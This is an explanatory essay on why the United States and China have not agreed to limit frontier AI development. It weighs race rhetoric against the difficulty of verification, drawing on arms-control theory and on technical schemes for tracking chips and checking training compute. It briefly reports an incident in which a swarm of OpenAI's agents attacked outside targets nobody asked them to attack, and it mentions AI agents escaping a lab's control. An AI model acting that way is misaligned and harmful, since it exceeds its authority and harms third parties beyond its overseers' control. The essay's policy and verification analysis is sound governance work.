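# Did the difficulty of verification prevent US–China agreements on AI risk?

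## What is missing between the United States and China on AI risk, and what are the rival explanations?

Companies in the United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many researchers, and some executives at those companies, fear that such models could do harm on a very large scale. Criminals or states might use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and developers might lose control of them. Such harm would cross borders, so people who worry about it have hoped that Washington and Beijing would agree on some common restraint. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a few points about AI, but on nothing that obliges either of them to develop it more slowly.

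Some critics argue that politicians and executives closed off cooperation by describing AI as a race between the United States and China that one side must win. One reply is that this rhetoric made little difference, because neither government could have checked whether the other was keeping to a limit on AI development, and rivals do not usually accept such limits on trust.

### Three kinds of agreement

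The United States and China have some agreement on AI risk. This matters because the difficulty of verification could explain the absence of only one kind of agreement.

A development limit is an agreed restriction on building more capable AI. The standard example is a cap on how much compute, or computing power, a developer in either country could use to train a single model. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder limit, in which the two countries would cap the gigawatts of additional data centres that companies may build, on the reasoning that self-improving AI systems would need huge amounts of additional capacity.

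Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notices and exchanges of information, lower the risk that one side misreads the other but do not limit either side's capabilities. The AI example is the channel for communicating about AI-related incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026. If AI agents escaped an American laboratory's control and attacked computers in Shanghai, American officials could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

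A declaration is a public statement of principle or intent with no means of checking compliance. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither gained the right to inspect the other's command system.

The record between the two countries is short:

- May 2024: officials hold a first dialogue on AI in Geneva and issue no joint statement.
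- November 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, agree the statement on nuclear weapons (a declaration).
- May 2026: President Donald Trump visits Xi in Beijing. The leaders touch on AI only lightly, and neither government mentions competition over technology in its official summary, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.
- September 2026: after a summit in Washington, the governments agree to set up the incident channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications (confidence-building measures), as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also plan a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
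- Also in 2026: the governments reach an understanding on military AI.
- December 2026: no development limit exists, binding or otherwise.

In the summer of 2026, the two sides were still far from agreeing to limit AI development. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the talks then planned for September to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The two governments would have to agree on that definition before they could cap frontier models.

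The main question, then, is why the United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development. A smaller one is why they had no hotline or declaration on AI before November 2024. Hotlines and declarations require little or no checking, so the difficulty of verification can hardly explain that delay.

### The race-framing claim

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge gave the claim its best-known early form in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018). They argued that an actual race and the rhetoric of a race are both dangerous. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. The rhetoric can help start a race and makes collaboration harder even before one begins, so they asked researchers to look for other ways of describing AI. In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Ó hÉigeartaigh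 doubted that China was in an all-out race for superhuman AI and warned that Americans who acted as if it were might start one.

According to this claim, when leaders describe AI as a contest with one winner, any gain for the other country looks like a loss and restraint looks like surrender. Officials who propose talks then lose political support at home, and the other government sees the rhetoric as hostile and responds in kind. As a result, talks either never start or produce very little.

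Good evidence supports the first link. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the same winner-takes-all view to many American policymakers and think tanks. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins". This view was already being challenged in 2019, when a Carnegie Endowment commentary pointed out that machine learning is a collection of many technologies and that nobody had made clear what "winning" would mean.

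The later links are harder to show. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in Singapore's Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The letter-writer concedes that the study covered the public, not leaders. This is a serious gap, because leaders decide whether to make treaties.

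### The verification reply

In arms control, compliance means doing what one has agreed to do, and verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. A government that complies fully may have no way to prove it, which will leave its rival about as nervous as if the government were cheating.

States verify agreements partly through inspections and data exchanges, which need the other side's consent. They also use "national technical means", their own tools for monitoring each other from outside, such as satellites. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

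AI is harder to observe than a missile silo, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, gives examples of what a checker might have to establish. These include that a given set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones, and that a training run follows the code and data the parties agreed on.

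With those terms in place, the reply in its strongest form runs as follows.

1. A limit on AI development costs each government something it values, such as economic growth, military capability or a lead over the other.
2. A government that keeps the limit while its rival secretly breaks it ends up worse off than if there had been no limit.
3. Each government therefore needs good evidence, early enough to react, that the other is complying.
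4. Neither government could get that evidence at a price it would pay, whether by watching from outside or by accepting inspections that might expose its own secrets.
5. Premises 1 to 4 would have been true whatever words leaders used about AI.

Conclusion: neither government would have accepted a development limit, even if nobody had ever called AI a race.

In this argument, distrust comes from incentives and missing information, so even two governments that were polite to each other would feel it. If the argument is right, critics of race talk have mistaken a symptom of the distrust for its cause.

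Premise 2 is less secure than it looks, because the harm to the honest party depends on how much a secret lead is worth, which sceptics of the race dispute. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country would be ahead on, by how much and for how long, and notes that drones also need minerals, factories and trained engineers. If a modest covert lead in models adds little military power, a government can tolerate some undetected cheating and accept much rougher verification, whereas almost no verification would be good enough if a lead of a few months were decisive.

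Premise 4 is partly technical and partly historical, since a government may lack evidence because nobody could collect it or because nobody tried. Premise 5 is the most important one for the critics to refute. If race talk discouraged governments from funding verification research, or made inspections politically impossible, then premise 4 would be true partly because of that talk, and the two explanations would no longer be rivals.

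Leaders' statements alone will not settle this, because a statement like "If we slow down, China will overtake us" is both race framing and a fair summary of premise 2.

### A need for the future or a cause in the past?

Many people hold views close to the verification reply, but most of them claim only that a future deal will need verification. This doesn't show that a lack of verification explains why no deal was reached before. There may have been another reason, such as little interest in making one.

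The most prominent recent text is "Pacing the Frontier", a request that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

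Only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the text. The passage about pressure and missing tools is the closest thing in this group to a diagnosis, which is that no country will slow down first and countries lack the tools to slow down together. The request does not use the words "China" or "verification", but Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, called in a separate comment for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

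Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

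- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Amodei calls this the key to making any promise about pace verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

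Amodei treats verification here as a future difficulty and does not say that it caused any earlier attempt to fail. He says there was no slowdown in 2023 because the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. The evaluators in the first step would also help little with China unless Beijing let them into Chinese companies.

Amodei comes very close to premise 2 when he argues that an American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China, because otherwise projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party that had not slowed down would pull ahead and might come to dominate democracies militarily. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, attacks this passage as a recommendation that inflames tension with the country whose help matters most. Both readings seem fair. The fear of an unrestrained rival is structural,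 but Amodei's fear of China in particular owes a good deal to its form of government, and better monitoring would not remove that part of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, and welcomed the new incident channel.

Beijing criticized the September essay. The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, as ABC News reported. The race-framing claim predicts this kind of reaction. But two weeks after the essay appeared, Beijing agreed to the incident channel with a US president who was boasting that America was ahead. Hostile rhetoric evidently did not rule out a measure that needed little verification. This is weak evidence,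 because it is a single case and Amodei does not speak for Washington.

Other advocates of verification also focus on what it could do in the future. Amodo argues that the right tools would let both countries slow down without naive trust, though it makes such tools and so has an interest in the matter. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for methods that can work between rivals with little trust in each other. These arguments are compatible with the claim that the difficulty of verification has prevented agreements, but they are not evidence for it.

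Even if future agreements will need verification, its difficulty prevented past ones only if the two governments would have agreed to a limit they could check. There are reasons to doubt that they would have. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that fixes it permanently in second place. This is a third explanation, which depends on neither rhetoric nor monitoring. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to use "the threat of throttling" as a bargaining chip for a deal that paces AI development on both sides. If Salib is right, the obstacle is the terms of the deal, and even perfect inspection would not make them acceptable to China.

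## Why would rivals refuse a limit they cannot check?

The verification reply takes its logic from a branch of political science that began with a puzzle about war. War is expensive, so two governments that can roughly foresee how one would end should prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. Arms races raise the same puzzle, because both sides pay for weapons that may leave neither safer. If the United States and China would both gain from slower and safer AI development, why have they not agreed to it?

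### Distrust between governments that understand each other

The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its classic form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. A good explanation of war has to show why the two governments cannot find such a division, or cannot keep to it. Fearon thought two explanations did this convincingly.

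One reason is that governments have private information about their own strength and reasons to lie about it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had better intelligence and might have avoided the war by sharing what it knew. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. AI creates a similar difficulty, since a government that wants to prove how far its developers have got, or that they have stopped, may have to reveal the methods that give them their advantage.

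The other explanation is a commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has any secrets. A country that is growing stronger may want to promise not to use its future strength to extract concessions, but once it is strong it will have reason to break the promise, and no world authority can enforce it. Its rival can foresee this and may choose to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon wrote that "lack of trust arises here from the situation", because the two governments fully understand each other's motives.

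*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it. A development limit that both sides could verify would reduce this danger, because neither country would gain the strength the other fears. If they could not verify the limit, each would still have to worry that the other was gaining that strength in secret.

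Fearon contrasts his account with the "spiral" model, in which governments distrust each other because they are unsure of each other's motives. Race rhetoric would increase this kind of distrust by making a rival look more hostile or ambitious than it is. Fearon accepts that such doubts matter and can make a commitment problem worse. Hostile talk could therefore still do harm, even though his argument shows that distrust can arise without it.

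### How quickly must cheating come to light?

Governments can sometimes keep a deal without a world authority, because each can threaten to end it if the other cheats. The threat works less well the longer cheating goes unnoticed. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, built this delay into a game in which two states first bargain over the terms of a deal and then decide, again and again, whether to keep it. A simple version of the second stage shows what verification has to achieve. It needs five quantities:

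- c is what a country receives per period while both show restraint.
- t is what it receives per period while it cheats and the other side has not noticed.
- r is what it receives per period once both are racing.
- D is the number of periods that pass before the other side detects the cheating.
- d is the discount factor, which measures patience. If d is 0.9, a payoff next period counts for 90% of the same payoff now.

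Keeping the deal for ever is worth c/(1 − d). Cheating brings t for D periods and r in every period after that, which is worth [t(1 − d^D) + r·d^D]/(1 − d) in total. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if

d^D ≥ (t − c)/(t − r).

For illustration, let t = 5, c = 3, r = 1 and d = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, the deal holds if each side can detect cheating within six periods. If the reward for cheating rises to t = 9, the right-hand side becomes 0.75 and detection must come within two periods. Inspectors who take four periods to detect cheating would therefore be adequate in the first case but not in the second.

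Nobody knows what t is for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an overview written with the United States and China in mind, assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade verification, because the gains from cheating may look very large. Bauschard doubts that a lead in AI would bring much advantage, which suggests that t is much lower. The two governments will act on what they believe t to be, so leaders who hold the winner-takes-all view will demand very fast detection, even if that view is wrong.

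Lopsided terms also raise the standard that verification has to meet. If an agreement favoured the United States, and restraint were worth only 2 per period to China with the other numbers as in the first example, China would have more to gain by cheating. The United States would then have to detect cheating within two periods instead of six. Fearon also found that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, and that governments bargain harder when they expect a deal to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. Salib's claim that China will not accept permanent second place fits these findings, so his objection to the terms is also relevant to verification.

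If cheating gains nothing, so that t is no greater than c, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the condition holds however long detection takes, so the deal needs no verification. Fearon gives air traffic control guidelines as an example of an agreement that largely enforces itself, since a country that ignored them would endanger its own aircraft. Many notifications work the same way. For example, Washington would have good reason to report escaped AI agents through the incident channel, because silence might bring retaliation. This does not hold for every message, since a government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

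The opposite case is harder to solve. The game assumes that after detection the cheater goes back to racing on equal terms, which may be wrong for AI. In his 1995 paper, Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation cannot restrain them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Suppose that some months of secret AI development would similarly win a country a lasting lead, worth at least c in every later period. The threat of a return to racing would not deter that country once it had the lead, however patient it was. Verification would therefore have to reveal the cheating early enough for the rival to respond before the lead became permanent.

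In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models such a deadline for a pause in frontier AI. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower progresses mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it catches up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the later the follower secretly restarts, the faster it catches up. It needs 8.6 months if it restarts after one year and 5.7 months if it restarts after two. A detection system that was fast enough at the start of the pause may therefore be too slow later.

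Gan also finds that deterrence may need surprisingly little detection. In this example, restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2, and the race that follows a failed breakout 1. A country that cheats therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating worse than restraint on average. This weakens the reply's claim that each government needs good evidence of the other's compliance. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government that feared for its survival might not accept that risk.

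As the time available to respond shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefits of the pause after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to one. Gan chose the payoffs in this example for illustration rather than estimating them. The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself, because a follower that cheats in this model overtakes the paused leader but still reaches the most advanced AI second. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might expose.

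### Why not let inspectors in?

Those secrets are central to the theory of arms control that Coe and Vaynman (2019) proposed in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They first object to the simplest version of the verification reply. A state that wants an agreement can open its territory to inspectors until its rival is satisfied, so the fear of cheating, though real, cannot explain why states make so few agreements. The theory has to explain why states so often refuse to allow such inspections.

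Coe and Vaynman's answer is the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base and what else it contains. In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other tries to find out. The first state can open itself to monitoring, which makes its cheating easier to detect but also gives the other state an advantage if the two come into conflict. A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating does not pay, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. There are three possible outcomes:

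- If the states can see enough from outside, they make a deal without inspections.
- If they need inspections, and the inspections would not give too much away, they make a deal that includes them.
- If any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other, they make no deal.

Surprisingly, the model implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Each could offer the other perfect monitoring, and both would save the cost of an arms race. In this version of the argument, the difficulty is that inspectors would also see other things. This gives a more precise meaning to the reply's premise that neither government could get good evidence "at a price it would pay".

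Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three sets of cases, one of which is Iraq after the Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. Iraq had largely complied by 1996, when it had suspended the programmes, but it could not safely prove this because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Iraq continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the offices of the agency that guarded him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

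Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could track a battleship, which took years to build in an open dockyard. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because the Admiralty did not want other countries to learn how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

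The third set comes from the Cold War and includes the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections. At a single missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

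The trade-off clearly mattered in these cases, but it is harder to say how often it decides the outcome. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases were important, but this doesn't show that the trade-off caused all of that spending. Politics also contributed to the 1987 treaty. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and a more suspicious leadership might have believed the generals. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

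The trade-off looks severe for AI because an inspector who checks what a data centre is computing could get close to the trained model, the methods that produced it, and any military work on the same chips. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for secretive states, and for states whose armed forces run the relevant sites, than for open societies where civilian firms own them. By that reasoning, Beijing has more to fear from inspectors than Washington does, as Moscow once did, though American companies may have more valuable trade secrets to lose. Coe and Vaynman also say that neutral inspectors whom both sides trust, or sensors good enough to make inspections unnecessary, could ease the trade-off. Whether either could work for AI is a technical question.

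### Telling permitted uses from banned ones

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but this causes much more trouble for some treaties than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference by two properties. The first is "distinguishability", or how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. A treaty needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low. The second is "integration", or how widespread the technology is in the armed forces and the economy. High integration means that each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

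Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Because some technologies changed over time, this gave them 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for a treaty. 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970 | Treaties with few or no inspections. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Treaties possible with close inspection of a narrow activity. 6 cases, including nuclear technology | "Dead zone". 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and space technology from 1970 |

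In the dead zone, a treaty would need intrusive inspections that would be too risky for either side to allow. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in these five cases, and it has serious verification problems.

Nuclear inspections are an obvious model for AI, but inspecting data centres could reveal more about a state's other activities. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because nuclear plants are separate from most of their other military and economic activity, and a visit to one reveals little about tanks, aircraft or other industries. A large data centre, by contrast, may serve hundreds of different customers.

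The best evidence in the study comes from two negotiations held in the same political climate. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles. Their talks on banning anti-satellite weapons were making no progress at the time, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In the late 1980s the two countries agreed on detailed missile inspections but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. Bad relations cannot easily explain these different outcomes, since the same two governments were involved in both sets of talks.

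Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI will probably fall into the dead zone, and that this will "doom the prospects for cooperation" on military AI. Signs of a system's purpose are likely to lie deep in its code, and AI is likely to spread through both the armed forces and the economy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that software is intangible, develops quickly and depends on complex supply chains, but still argues for arms control.

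This conclusion is an extrapolation, because none of Vaynman and Volpe's 29 cases closely resembles AI. They describe AI as an enabling technology, and they left enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, out of their data. They had good reason to, since including these technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it is.

Applying the theory to a development limit also raises a more basic problem. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an inspector can tell military AI from civilian AI, but a cap on the computing power used in training would apply to both, so the inspector would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the interwar period, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles rather than only military ones. Spies could probably have checked such a ban without inspections, but it would have done too much harm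 to the civilian economy. Broad limits on AI involve the same trade-off. A cap on the gigawatts of new data centres would be easier to check than a ban on one kind of training, but it would also hold back harmless uses.

For technologies that fall into the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour rather than capabilities. Other countries can often see behaviour without inspections, but they can respond to a violation only after it has done damage.

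### What each explanation predicts

If the difficulty of verification explains why the US and China have not agreed to limit AI development, the record of their relations on AI should show three things. The race-framing claim implies something different in each case.

1. Talks break down over monitoring terms. When the two governments discuss limits, they should get stuck on who may inspect what. If race framing is the main obstacle, talks should fail before anyone drafts monitoring terms, because officials would pay a political price for proposing restraint at all. If Salib is right, they should fail over which country stays ahead. This test has a weakness that Fearon identified in 1998. Governments that expect monitoring to fail have no reason to negotiate seriously in the first place, so the difficulty of verification could also produce a record with no serious talks. In that case the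 only useful evidence would be about why officials did not try.

2. The two governments agree on measures that need no checking. If cheating gains nothing, poor verification is no reason to refuse, so hotlines, notifications and some declarations should come early and survive bad relations. If race framing is the main obstacle, even these should stall while leaders talk about winning, and a long delay in agreeing to them would count against the verification reply. Their mere existence proves less, because easy measures are also the cheapest politically. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes to start with confidence-building and transparency measures because governments do not yet have the political will for a full agreement.

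3. Results improve as verification improves. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on missiles, partly because the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the United States demanded. In the 1970s they agreed to limit long-range missiles without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles, which the Soviet Union had begun to put in underground silos while its space rockets still used open launch sites. On either account, agreement became possible when each side could see what it needed to see, although the two countries had by then also reached rough nuclear parity, which made a deal more attractive. If race framing is the main obstacle to limits on AI, agreements should instead follow changes in what leaders say about each other, and better monitoring tools should make little difference until the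 rhetoric changes.

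## Could limits on AI development have been verified?

The verification reply is that neither government could get good evidence of the other's compliance on terms it would accept. Which terms to accept is a political choice, but how much inspectors could have learned from a given amount of access is a technical question. The answer depends on the date, because verification tools improved between 2023 and 2026 while the number of chips to monitor grew, and it depends even more on the rule being verified. Researchers have studied a cap on training compute more closely than any other limit on development, so it makes a good test case.

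### What would inspectors have to establish?

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the chips perform. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The cap is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other proposals that would start the ban at 10^25 or 10^27.

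These differences matter a great deal to an inspector. Suppose that an H100, the NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power, performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^24 operations then takes about 29,000 chip-days, and sites of different sizes would reach each cap in roughly these times:

| Cap (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
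|---|---|---|---|
| **10^24** | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| **10^25** | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| **10^27** | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A secret site with 10,000 chips would break MIRI's cap in three days, but it would need eight years to break the loosest one.

Under any of these caps, inspectors have to know at once where the chips are, what they computed, and whether there is a large undeclared site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a monitoring scheme is only as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected.

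Inspectors could audit a declared site through "compute accounting". A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 285,000 of them were used for permitted work, 15,000 remain unexplained, which is about half of what a run of 10^24 operations needs. If the cap were 10^24, two months of unexplained chip-days would be enough to hide a violation. If it were 10^27, it would take about 160 years to accumulate enough. Inspectors therefore need almost perfect records to verify a low cap, but only fairly rough ones to verify a high cap.

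### Finding the chips

Satellite imaging is the oldest method, and it can be done without anyone's permission. A large data centre can be recognised by its cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but are much less reliable below that. Their evidence is a single open-source study in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may do better.

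Electricity records can help, but getting them usually requires the power company's co-operation. They are also ambiguous, since cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw large, steady loads too. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, which was probably too low because many Chinese sites were missing from the data.

Inspectors could instead use a registry to track each new chip from the factory to a data centre, because the supply chain depends on so few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking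 chips is more promising than searching for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking to be enough for new chips today, since nobody could secretly build a factory to make them.

The chips that companies have already bought are a harder problem. The research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but this does not show where the chips are, and its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They say nobody could completely rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government was deliberately hiding, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. This uncertainty would make a cap of 10^24 unworkable, by the figures in the table, but is much less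 serious for a cap of 10^27.

Epoch AI worked from public sources, without the declarations and sales records that two co-operating governments could demand from their companies. A treaty would therefore start with a better list, but it would also have to cover data centres in other countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on NVIDIA chips rented through cloud services in Thailand. An inspector who visited only data centres in China would have missed that run.

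Tracking AI chips was probably easier in 2023, when there were far fewer of them. MIRI's researchers warn that delay makes tracking harder, and they thought in 2025 that large secret state-run facilities probably did not exist yet.

### Finding out what the chips computed

#### Inspectors in the building

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can visit it, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart judged that governments could do this immediately. It needs no new technology, so it would also have been possible in 2023. MIRI's draft would go further by gathering chips into monitored sites, giving inspectors continuing physical access to them, and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) anywhere else.

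Counting chips does not show whether they are training a new model or only running a finished one. One crude solution is for inspectors to have the operator turn the chips off and then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort when nothing else gives enough certainty.

Scher and Thiergart describe a less drastic option. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to it, which takes far more data than sending text to users. Inspectors could therefore let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code, which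 makes the method unusually attractive to a government with secrets to protect. However, researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which weakens the method.

#### Records and spot checks

To confirm that a site did the work it declared, inspectors can repeat some of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. As the site works, it divides the computation into short stretches and saves the data at the start and end of each one.
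2. It gives the inspectors a "cryptographic commitment" for each stretch. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone altered the data afterwards.
3. The inspectors choose some stretches at random, and the operator produces the data for them.
4. The inspectors check the data against the commitments, run the stretches again and compare the results.

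Inspectors do not have to repeat much of the work. If 5% of the recorded stretches are false, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95), whether the site recorded ten thousand stretches or ten million. These checks cannot reveal work that the site never recorded, so inspectors also need the chip-day accounts.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a working verification system for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt a model. The system runs on standard equipment and accepts small discrepancies, because rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results on different runs. But a customer checking whether a supplier did the work properly has a much easier task than a government that suspects a rival state.

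The main obstacle is finding somewhere to run the checks. The saved data would include the developer's model and methods, which neither country would hand to the other's inspectors. The checks would therefore have to run in a data centre that both countries have examined and neither controls. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that someone build a pilot data centre to show how the parts of a verification system would work together.

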